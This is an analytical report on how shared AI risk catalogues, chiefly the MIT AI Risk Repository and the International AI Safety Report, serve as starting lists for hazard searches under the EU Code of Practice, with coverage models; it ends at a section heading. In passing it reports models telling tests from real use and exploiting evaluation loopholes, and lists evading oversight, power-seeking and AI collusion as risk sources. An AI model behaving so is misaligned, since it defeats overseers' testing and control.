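# Shared AI risk catalogues as starting points for developers' hazard searches

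## What shared AI risk catalogues are and how developers are asked to use them

A risk catalogue is a published list of AI risks that its compilers intend for use by more than one organisation. Companies that build large AI models can consult one when they decide what to test a new model for. Some dangers are already named in law or covered by a company's own safety framework (its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them). Developers have to search for any others, and a catalogue is an obvious place to start. It is an open question whether starting there widens the search or leads every developer to the same familiar risks.

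The MIT AI Risk Repository, one of the two main examples here, is a public database of more than 1,700 risks. Its compilers extracted them from 74 earlier lists and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The project's home page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, offers the database as a common frame of reference for groups including developers, auditors, policymakers and regulators.

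The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. A large group of experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first published it in January 2025. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses the evidence for each in prose.

### Terms

A hazard is a possible source of harm from an AI model or system, before anyone has estimated how likely or severe the harm is. A puddle on a shop floor is an everyday example. Risk adds an estimate of how likely a customer is to slip on the puddle and how badly the fall would hurt them. EU law also defines risk in terms of probability and severity, but catalogues use the word more loosely. The 24 MIT subdomains, for instance, don't include probabilities, so they mostly describe hazards.

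A taxonomy is a catalogue that sorts risks into defined categories. A repository is a database that collects entries from many published lists, called source documents. The MIT project is a repository that sorts its entries using two taxonomies, one by domain and one by cause.

"Seed list" describes how a list is used, not a kind of document. A traveller who adds her own medicines to a friend's packing list is using it as a seed list, but if she packs only what is on it, she is using it as a limit. An open-ended search is an attempt to find hazards that are not already on any list, such as when a grandparent crawls round the living room at a toddler's height before a visit to see what is within reach. Hazards in the catalogue being used are on-list, and all others are off-list.

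### The two tracks of Measure 2.1

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not say clearly how. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products that others build on them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies a method. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's chairs assumed while drafting that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text.

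Commitment 2 of the chapter is about identifying systemic risks. Under Measure 2.1 a signatory follows two tracks and has to complete both.

On the first track the developer compiles its own list of risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic. It works from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1:

- risks to public health
- risks to safety
- risks to public security
- risks to fundamental rights
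- risks to society as a whole

The appendix also gives examples of risks that signatories "will draw upon". They cover major accidents, critical infrastructure, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. So the Code contains a short catalogue of its own, which signatories use as a starting list in the first track.

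The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each entry. Appendix 1.2 sets out three essential characteristics, which repeat the Act's definition of systemic risk, and six contributing ones. A risk counts as more clearly systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities or with its reach, materialises quickly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few actors do disproportionate damage. The developer uses this analysis to decide which entries are systemic risks of its model, and drops the rest.

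Suppose a model gives nearly identical planting advice to farmers across a continent, so that one mistake could spoil a season's crop everywhere at once. None of the examples in Appendix 1.1 describes this hazard, though a developer could identify it by thinking about economic security. The danger grows with the number of users. But an older, weaker model with as many users might give equally uniform advice, so a developer who reads the first essential characteristic strictly (the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities) could remove the hazard from the list. The first track can therefore miss hazards that nobody thinks of, as well as some that a developer identifies but judges not to be systemic.

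The second track involves neither compiling nor filtering. The developer takes up the four specified systemic risks of Appendix 1.4, whatever its own analysis might have concluded:

- CBRN: the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by lowering the barriers for malicious actors.
- Loss of control: humans lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
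- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

Measure 2.2 then calls for scenarios describing how each risk from either track might materialise. Their number and level of detail need only be "appropriate", which gives the developer a lot of discretion.

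### The 37 sources of risk

Appendix 1.3 is the part of the Code that could help most with hazards not already on a list, because it names features from which harm might arise without specifying the harm. These features include capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). They also include affordances, which the appendix groups with other sources and which concern the model's setting, meaning what it has access to, who uses it and how well its developer protects it.

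| Kind of source | Items in Appendix 1.3, shortened |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | offensive cyber; CBRN and other weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-horizon planning; self-reasoning; evading oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research; handling several modalities; using tools; controlling physical systems |
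| Propensities (10) | misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; hallucination and misinformation; discriminatory bias; unreliability; lawlessness; resistance to goal modification and power-seeking; collusion with other AI systems; conflict or mis-coordination with them |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; removable guardrails; exposure to model theft; weak infrastructure security; number of users; offence-defence balance; vulnerability of the affected environment; lack of explainability; interaction with other AI systems; inappropriate use |

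The drafters call these sources non-exhaustive. The glossary supports this by defining "including" as introducing a set that is open-ended and is also the minimum. A more thorough developer could pair each of the 37 sources with each of the five types of risk and consider what risks might fall under each of the 185 pairings, though the Code does not require this.

Six of the 14 capabilities (cyber offence, CBRN, manipulation, self-reasoning, self-replication and the automation of AI research) also appear, in much the same words, in the descriptions of the four specified risks. A team that works down the capability list will therefore spend much of its time on risks that the second track already covers. The 13 affordances are more likely to lead it to other risks, because items such as the number of users or the vulnerability of an ecological environment have no particular tie to the four.

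### Information from outside the company

When compiling its first-track list, the developer must consider three kinds of information. The first is research that is not tied to a particular model, such as the literature reviews, incident databases, trend forecasts, expert panels and community consultations listed in Measure 3.1. The second is what the developer knows about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. The third is relevant information from the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models), from the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts that advises it, or from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The text gives one example of such an initiative, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

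Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1 name neither the MIT repository nor the International AI Safety Report. A developer may choose to include either one in a literature review. If the AI Office used the endorsement clause to endorse a catalogue, reading that catalogue could become close to compulsory. Even then, developers would have to take the information into account but would not have to adopt every entry.

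The chapter also calls for open-ended testing, but at a later stage, after the developer has identified a systemic risk. This testing is part of the model evaluations in Measure 3.2, which the developer runs to "improve the understanding of the systemic risk". A tester looking for odd behaviour related to cyber offence may well find something related to a different risk, and the developer can use that in its next round of identification.

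### What the four specified risks get that others do not

The difference between the tracks grows at Measure 4.1, where the developer decides which risks are acceptable. For each identified risk, the developer defines tiers, which are levels of danger based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may use other acceptance criteria, unless it is one of the four specified risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation). The developer must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far.

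| | Four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| How it enters the assessment | automatically | the developer must think of it and judge it systemic |
| Scenarios, evaluations, risk estimates | always | only once identified |
| Measurable tiers | always | once identified, unless tiers are unsuitable |

Every later step of the procedure applies to "each identified systemic risk", so none of them covers a hazard that the developer never identifies. CSET saw an advantage in tiers that companies fix beforehand, since a company cannot then relax its tolerance just before a release, but this does not help with a hazard for which no one wrote a tier. The easiest way to comply is therefore to assess the four specified risks thoroughly and identify few others, though this does not prove that developers neglect the first track.

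### Legal standing and guidance up to December 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the AI Act by other means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. By September 2026 that page listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list. The Commission has undertaken to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, so the wording of Measure 2.1 matters more than "voluntary" suggests.

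Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models already on the market when the rules first applied in August 2025, the powers start a year later than for other models, according to the Maltese data protection authority's notice *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The safety questions in the requests concerned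 security, external evaluation and the monitoring of released models.

There is less guidance on how to identify risks. In October 2026 the European Commission's digital directorate published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal reading of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company answers for risk. It includes implementation priorities and a checklist. No comparable reading of Commitment 2 seems to have appeared by early December, though this is hard to confirm. The closest equivalent is the work of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum of signatories that the AI Office chairs. Its third meeting covered forecasting and the identification of scenarios involving manipulation, one of the four specified risks, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

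The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November 2026 the Scientific Panel scoped its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, CBRN and loss of control. Evaluations are a method, and the other topics are all specified risks except "socio-technical risks", which could cover a great deal. The panel might have been expected to look further beyond the specified risks, since its job includes alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. But it had only been appointed in June and its members could propose further topics, so this list is weak evidence about what it will focus on.

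### Individual and joint coverage

Whether catalogues help can depend on whether we measure individual or joint coverage, because one can rise while the other falls. Let *H* be the set of real hazards and *Fᵢ* the subset that developer *i* finds. Individual coverage is the share of *H* that one developer finds, |*Fᵢ*| / |*H*|. Joint coverage is the share that at least one developer finds, |*F₁* ∪ … ∪ *Fₙ*| / |*H*|.

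In a hypothetical example, three developers search for the same ten hazards. Without a catalogue, each finds three hazards that the others miss, so individual coverage is 30% and joint coverage is 90%. If all three use a catalogue that lists five of the ten, and each finds only those five, individual and joint coverage are both 50%. If each developer also finds one unlisted hazard that the others miss, individual coverage is 60%, twice what it was without the catalogue, but joint coverage is 80%, still below the original 90%.

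The example assumes that the three developers found different hazards before they had the catalogue. If they had all found the same three on their own, joint coverage would have started at 30%, and the catalogue would have raised both individual and joint coverage. The catalogue's effect on joint coverage therefore depends on how much developers' searches overlap without a list, and how much they still search beyond the list once they have one.

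To measure individual coverage, an experimenter could compare similar searchers with and without a catalogue, on a case whose hazards someone else already knows, and count on-list and off-list finds separately. A higher total alone would be weak evidence, because searchers with a catalogue may find more of the listed hazards but fewer of the unlisted ones. To measure joint coverage, an experimenter has to pool the finds of several searchers and count the distinct ones, which isn't possible when a study reports only averages per person. Developers' published frameworks can show how much the hazards they identify overlap, but not what the same companies would have found without a shared list. Incidents reveal a few members of *H* after the fact, but nobody has the whole set.

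The best records for this purpose are probably not public. Under Measure 7.3, each signatory describes its first-track identification process in a report to the AI Office, but Measure 10.2 requires public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore compare the lists, which rival developers mostly cannot do. This also limits the practical value of joint coverage, because a hazard that one company finds and keeps to itself counts towards the total without protecting other companies' users.

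## What the catalogues contain and leave out

If all developers start from the same catalogue, they will all see the hazards it lists, but each would have to find any others alone. What it lists depends on which sources the compilers searched and what they excluded.

### How the MIT team compiled its repository

For *The AI Risk Repository* (*Patterns*, 2026), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for documents that propose a broad classification of AI risks and copied out the categories, rather than searching for hazards directly.

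In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for records that combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "hazard". This search, reference lists, later citations and a first round of expert suggestions together produced 17,288 different records.

Two reviewers screened 7,945 of these records with ASReview, a program that uses each screening decision to move promising records to the front of the queue. They left the other 9,343 unread once they had met most of their stopping conditions, one of which was 50 irrelevant records in a row. The program had placed one of four papers the team already knew to be important several thousand records further down the queue. A second ranking model placed it within the first two records. The team caught that paper because they were looking for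 it, but they could not check for documents they had never heard of.

The reviewers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They have since added 31 of the 122 that people recommended to them.

| How the document reached the team | Source documents |
|---|---|
| Database search, April 2024 | 21 |
| Reference lists and later citations | 13 |
| First round of expert suggestions | 9 |
| Recommendations, May 2024 to December 2025 | 31 |

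More than half of the 74 source documents came from recommendations. The paper describes no second database search, and the repository now grows through submissions, contact with authors and expert advice. A list that none of these people know about will probably be left out.

The team extracted 1,725 entries from the 74 documents. Each entry is a category or subcategory in the source's own wording. If ten documents list leaks of personal data, the database has ten entries for that hazard, so the number of different hazards must be much smaller than 1,725.

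### How the team sorted the entries

Slattery and colleagues used a method called best-fit framework synthesis, which adapts an existing classification instead of inventing one. It works as follows:

1. Choose a published classification that comes close to what is needed.
2. Sort a sample of entries into its categories.
3. Collect the entries that fit nowhere and look for themes among them.
4. Add, split or rename categories to make room for those themes.
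5. Repeat with more entries until all the relevant ones fit.

The team based the domain taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of harm, on the six areas in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. One member sorted 100 entries into these areas and found that many of the entries that didn't fit concerned failures and safety problems of the AI system itself, so the team added a seventh domain. They also added subdomains for competition between developers and for failures of governance. After sorting another 100 entries, they reworded labels that applied only to language models. One person then sorted the remaining 577, and the team split a subdomain that had combined AI systems' goals with their capabilities. This brought the number of subdomains to 23, and a 24th came later.

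| Area in Weidinger and colleagues | MIT domain | Share of entries | Share of source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
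| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| (none) | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |

The second taxonomy sorts entries by cause. It builds on a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through their environment or independently. The MIT coders found "cause" too vague to apply, so they instead record who or what brings the risk about (a human, an AI system or other) and whether the outcome is intended (yes, no or other). They also record when the risk occurs (before deployment, after it or other).

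Slattery and colleagues classified 62% of the entries from published lists as risks that arise after deployment and only 13% as risks that arise before it. Fewer than 2% describe an AI system that intentionally causes harm before deployment, for example during training or internal testing. The counts alone don't show whether researchers have neglected such hazards or think they are unlikely.

### The starting classification as a lens

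Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the classification they start from acts as a "lens" on all the entries and may shift their meaning away from what the original authors intended. To limit this, the coders kept to the exact wording of each source.

The seventh domain suggests that the starting classification does not rigidly determine the result, since that classification had no place for what became the largest group of entries. But the method adds a category only when an entry fits nowhere else. An entry that fits tolerably well in an existing category never leads to a new one, even if it describes a risk that nobody had in mind when the classification was made.

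The subdomains also differ in breadth. One, "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", covers malware, chemical and biological weapons, and lethal autonomous weapons, while the discrimination and toxicity domain is split into three subdomains, one of which accounts for only 1% of entries. A company working through the 24 subdomains could consider cyberattacks and mark the whole subdomain as complete without considering pathogens. The EU Code prevents this particular omission by making cyber offence and CBRN separate compulsory risks, but there is no comparable safeguard for the hazards in other broad subdomains.

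About 13% of the entries are not classified in the domain taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues explain that these lacked the necessary detail or did not meet their definition of a risk. Leaving most of them out probably does no harm, but a vague entry may be an early attempt to describe a new risk.

### Wider than a typical list

The source documents cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains each, with a range of 1 to 20. The most common subdomain, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, appears in 63% of the documents. Multi-agent risks, such as collusion or cascading failures among interacting AI systems, appear in 7%. AI welfare, the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient, appears in two documents (3%).

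These figures are a good reason to use the pooled list. A developer that started from one typical document would find only a third of the subdomains, and almost certainly not AI welfare. The MIT taxonomy gives AI welfare its own line, just as it does discrimination. Pooling therefore shows people rare ideas they would otherwise miss, which should raise individual coverage.

Published lists may also be getting broader. When the repository appeared in 2024, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough list missed about 30% of the pooled risks. The broadest list now covers 20 of 24 subdomains, missing 17%. The first version's sources cover an average of 7.8 subdomains and those added since cover 9.3, calculated from the paper's counts for each document. But the later sources all came through recommendations, and people may tend to recommend broad lists.

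The full database's advantage shrinks when it is compared with a well-chosen pair of lists. According to the paper's table, two of the source documents together touch all 24 subdomains: the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues touches 13, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Risto Uuk and colleagues, touches 18. This match is partly to be expected, because the MIT subdomains grew out of the 2022 taxonomy, and Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both the 2025 list and the repository. The table also counts a subdomain if the coders found even one entry for it. Even so, the full database mostly adds detail within subdomains to what such a pair covers. Developers may get their useful ideas from that detail, since a label like "lack of capability or robustness" suggests little without the examples under it.

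### What the inclusion rules keep out

The repository can include only risks that someone has already published, and only in certain kinds of document. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents in languages other than English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. They also excluded lists for a single sector or location, and they advise readers with a narrow interest, such as medical diagnostics, to consult specialised taxonomies as well. After registering their protocol, they added a rule excluding documents on a single category of risk.

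The single-risk rule probably matters most for new hazards. Someone who notices a new hazard usually writes a paper about it rather than a survey of all AI risks. Under the rule, the hazard isn't catalogued until someone includes it in a broader list.

Multi-agent risks illustrate the delay. The paper's references include *Secret Collusion among Generative AI Agents* (2024) by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues, so researchers were writing about such hazards by then. But Slattery and colleagues had not added a multi-agent subdomain by the end of the revisions they document. All five documents that now count towards it joined the repository in 2025. Either the earlier lists contained nothing on the subject, or the coders did not recheck them against the new subdomain, in which case 7% is too low. The team does not apply the rule strictly, since one of the five is entirely about multi-agent risks,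 and an expert's recommendation can evidently shorten the delay.

The gaps between updates add to the delay. In *Repository Updates* (2024), the MIT AI Risk Repository team said it intended to publish an update every quarter in 2025, but the history in its *Repository Update* (2025) lists only two that year, in April and December. The December update added a British government discussion paper written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, two years after the paper was published. In August 2026, an index maintained by the MIT AI Risk Initiative still listed December 2025 as the latest version. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), from October, repeats the count of 1,725 risks from 74 documents, so a developer that consulted the database that autumn was using a list almost a year old.

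Slattery and colleagues expect new kinds of risk to emerge where their domains meet, for instance when language models control robots. But they list interactions between risks among the things they could not capture, and their database is not well suited to showing them because each entry was put in the single most relevant subdomain. A developer could combine subdomains, but would have to work out how they connect.

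On these figures, the repository is likely to widen the search of a developer that would otherwise have used one ordinary list, but it offers much less to a developer that already reads widely. It gives no direct help with hazards that nobody has written down. Estimating how many of those remain is a separate problem, and the answer depends on how independently the original authors searched.

### Using the subdomains as a checklist

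Slattery and colleagues advise companies to use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment". They say an organisation can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it deals with each relevant subdomain. This comes close to using the catalogue as a limit, because the advice to developers makes no provision for hazards outside the 24 subdomains.

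Neil Thompson, one of the repository's authors, described another use in ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. He wanted to use the list to examine how organisations respond, and to notice if everyone concentrates on one type of risk while overlooking others of similar importance. This comparison across organisations could reveal a listed hazard that they all ignore, but not one missing from the list.

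*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), another catalogue, questions whether the repository works as a practical instrument at all, calling it "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it". The Eticas taxonomy is meant for auditors, so the contrast favours it, but it is true that a subdomain does not specify what a tester should try.

A checklist also works only if people interpret its items in the same way. Slattery and colleagues state that they have not formally tested whether outside users can sort new risks reliably. Two companies might therefore classify the same risk differently, which would make their lists harder to compare. A single reviewer coded each entry, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that doing the extraction and coding twice would have reduced the risk of error, so the coverage figures are approximate.

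A model that gives farmers across a continent the same planting advice could lead many of them to make the same mistake at once. One reviewer might file this hazard under "overreliance and unsafe use", and another under "lack of capability or robustness". A third might decide that the catalogue omits it, since neither description mentions many users making the same mistake at once. Two companies could therefore record the same hazard under different headings, or use one heading for different hazards.

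### The International AI Safety Report 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the report, is a much shorter catalogue with much more evidence per item. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace their mandate to the governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They write mainly for policymakers, not developers, and make no specific policy recommendations.

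More than 100 experts contributed to the report. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, senior researchers, and representatives of civil society and industry then commented on a consolidated draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so some of the developers that might consult the report could comment on it in draft. The writers kept full discretion over the content.

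The report has eight chapters on risks, in three groups. Half of them match the specified risks of the EU Code:

| Group | Chapter | Specified risk in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | none |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | harmful manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | cyber offence |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | CBRN (in part) |
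| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | none |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | none |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | none |

Signatories of the Code must already assess the four topics that the report and the Code share, so the report adds four topics as a seed list for the Code's first track. The report also uses "systemic" more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues apply the word only to the labour market and human autonomy, while the Code uses it for every risk that a signatory must assess, including cyberattacks. A reader who moves from one document to the other could easily mistake the report's third group for the complete list of systemic risks.

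The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, among other topics. After what Bengio describes as extensive consultation, the writers narrowed the scope of the later edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that careful analysis is especially valuable there because uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other work, such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

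This is a sensible division of labour for governments, which can read both bodies' work. But a new edition of a catalogue can drop hazards as well as add them, and a developer that treats the latest edition as its list will not find four subjects that are still hazards. When the MIT team coded the 2025 edition, it found 11 of the 24 subdomains, including four that correspond to the dropped subjects. The latest edition also adds a chapter on human autonomy, whereas the MIT team had found nothing in the 2025 edition to place under loss of human agency and autonomy.

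None of the eight chapters is about unidentified hazards. In the report's summary of recent developments, Bengio and colleagues' closest warning is that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. This is a different problem from a hazard that nobody has named, because even a listed capability can go undetected. But the two can occur together. Developers sometimes discover an unlisted hazard because a model does something odd in a test, and they would lose that chance with a model that behaves well only in tests.

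### Catalogues built from policies and from incidents

Other compilers start from different material, which changes the risks they can find. Yi Zeng and colleagues built AIR 2024 from eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, they extracted 314 types of risk and arranged them in four tiers, and a companion benchmark, AIR-Bench, tests models for these risks. The catalogue can therefore include only risks that a regulator or a company's policy team had already noticed.

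AIAAIC maintains a public record of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and algorithms. Its taxonomy lists harms, meaning damage that people or the environment suffer, whereas AIR 2024 lists types of risk. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes how a working group of more than 25 volunteers identified nine types of harm and 69 specific harms. The group drew on the incident record, earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and concentrated on near-term harms.

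The group also tested its own categories for faults. Between February and April 2024, its members made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. For each incident they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all annotators agree. Low agreement pointed to an unclear definition or a gap, and the group revised the taxonomy weekly. This tested usability more directly than anything the MIT team has reported, although nobody outside the working group had taken part by the time of the paper.

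| Catalogue | What it lists | What it draws on | MIT subdomains covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk | 74 published lists | 24 by construction |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | topics discussed in prose | scientific evidence | 11 |
| AIR 2024 | 314 types of risk | regulations and corporate policies | 11 |
| AIAAIC taxonomy | 69 specific harms | incidents, earlier taxonomies, rights charters | 13 |

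The number of entries is a poor guide to breadth. AIR 2024 has more than four times as many entries as the AIAAIC taxonomy but covers fewer subdomains. The MIT coders also found nothing in either catalogue that belonged in the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, which includes AI systems pursuing goals of their own. NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile that the US standards institute NIST published in 2024, covers 10 subdomains, but only one of them, lack of transparency, is in that domain. A developer that relied on any of these three catalogues could overlook loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks.

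These gaps result from how the compilers worked. An incident record contains only what has already gone wrong, so a harm that has not yet occurred can enter only through the other material. However, AIAAIC needs only a public report of an incident, while the MIT team needs someone to have written a classification first. The AIAAIC group expects to keep adding specific harms as new incidents come in. Abercrombie and colleagues quote a United Nations advisory body that called a comprehensive list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand", but they still consider the attempt worthwhile as long as the list keeps changing.

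A developer that wants a wider starting point may gain more from two catalogues that draw on different kinds of sources than from two that draw on the same kind. The MIT repository has begun to mix kinds of sources. Its December 2025 update added one taxonomy based on 499 reported incidents with generative AI and another based on 135 incidents with chatbots.

### Who borrowed from whom

Some of the 74 source documents repeat or draw on earlier work, so they represent fewer than 74 separate searches for hazards. Weidinger and colleagues wrote three of them, published in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the 2021 and 2022 versions both cover 13 subdomains. The International AI Safety Report appears twice, as an interim version and as the 2025 edition, with 11 subdomains each time. Twenty of the source documents are narrative reviews or surveys of existing work, which is the most common method, and another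 seven are systematic reviews. A hazard may therefore appear in many documents because many people noticed it independently or because they read the same paper.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, names the MIT repository as the work most similar to it. The MIT team added the paper's list in 2025, and it now covers 20 subdomains, more than any other source document. The resemblance does not prove that Gipiškis and colleagues took categories from the repository, but they had seen it, so their list is not fully independent evidence that the repository's categories are the right ones.

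Some catalogues also share authors. Stephen Casper co-wrote the MIT paper and belongs to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Carina Prunkl, one of that report's two lead writers, wrote the 2025 taxonomy of systemic risks with Uuk, Slattery and others. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lucia Velasco, who are in the report's writing group, also co-wrote the taxonomy. Experts who work on several catalogues can spread good ideas between them quickly, but they can also overlook the same risk in each. A developer who compared those catalogues would then see no disagreement that might reveal the omission.

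Some of the material in the MIT repository comes from developers themselves. Google DeepMind is the most common affiliation among the source documents, with six. Six of the repository's seven domains derive from the taxonomy that Weidinger and colleagues published. Another source document, AIR 2024, draws on corporate policies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that companies in turn use the repository to build their own taxonomies and controls. A developer that consults it may therefore be reading, in part, a rearrangement of what it and its competitors have already written.

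Researchers are now using the categories to study regulation. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), MIT researchers worked with the centre to map more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. Such a map can show a regulator which listed risks the law neglects, but it would not reveal the neglect of a hazard outside the taxonomy, because that hazard would have no category of its own.

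## What models of several searchers predict

A hazard missing from every catalogue can still become known if just one developer finds it. Simple probability shows how a shared list changes the chance of that, and when a list that helps each developer individually leaves the group worse off.

### Five developers and 100 hazards

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 100 hazards, a catalogue names 60 of them, and five developers search independently. Without the catalogue, each developer has a 0.3 chance of finding any given hazard, so each finds 30 on average. The chance that all five miss a given hazard is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so together they find about 83 on average.

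With the catalogue, each developer spends most of its time working through the list, so it finds 90% of the 60 on-list hazards but only 10% of the 40 off-list ones. That is 54 + 4 = 58 hazards, almost twice as many as before. Together the five developers find practically all of the on-list hazards. But the probability that all five miss a given off-list hazard is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so together they find only about 16 of the 40.

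| | On-list (60) | Off-list (40) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer, without the list | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Each developer, with the list | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| All five together, without the list | 50 | 33 | 83 |
| All five together, with the list | 60 | 16 | 76 |

Without the list, the five developers together found 50 of the 60 hazards on it, so the list could add only ten to their joint total. They found 17 fewer off-list hazards when they used it.

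The result depends on how much the search beyond the list suffers. Let *q* be the chance that a developer with the list finds a given off-list hazard. Almost everything that the five miss is then off-list, so they miss about 40(1 − *q*)⁵ hazards. Without the list they miss 100 × 0.7⁵, or 16.8. The two are equal when:

40(1 − *q*)⁵ = 16.8

(1 − *q*)⁵ = 0.42

*q* ≈ 0.16

The list therefore reduces joint coverage only if each developer's chance of finding an off-list hazard falls from 0.3 to below about 0.16. Individual coverage rises in this example even if that chance falls to zero. A developer that never looked beyond the list would still find 54 hazards instead of 30, so a company that looked only at its own results would see no sign of a problem.

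The break-even point also depends on how many developers are searching:

| Developers | Found together without the list | Found together with the list (*q* = 0.1) | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 58 | none |
| 3 | 66 | 71 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 83 | 76 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 97 | 86 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 99.5 | 92 | 0.26 |

In this model, a group of up to three developers gains from the list, and a larger group loses. A large group of independent searchers finds nearly everything without a list, so a list adds little and can greatly disrupt their searches. The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers. If those providers searched like the developers in the model, the list would leave them worse off as a group.

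A broader catalogue is safer. If it named 80 of the 100 hazards, the break-even point for five developers would drop to about 0.03, so they could almost stop searching beyond it without any joint loss.

### When developers would have found the same hazards anyway

The loss disappears if all five developers would have found the same hazards without the list, as in the earlier example with three developers. Joint coverage without the list is then 30 instead of 83, and the list raises it to at least 58.

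Real companies probably fall somewhere in between. They don't copy each other's risk assessments, but their staff read much of the same research. Even without any contact, their searches could overlap a great deal, because some hazards are easier to spot than others.

### Why independent searchers miss the same things

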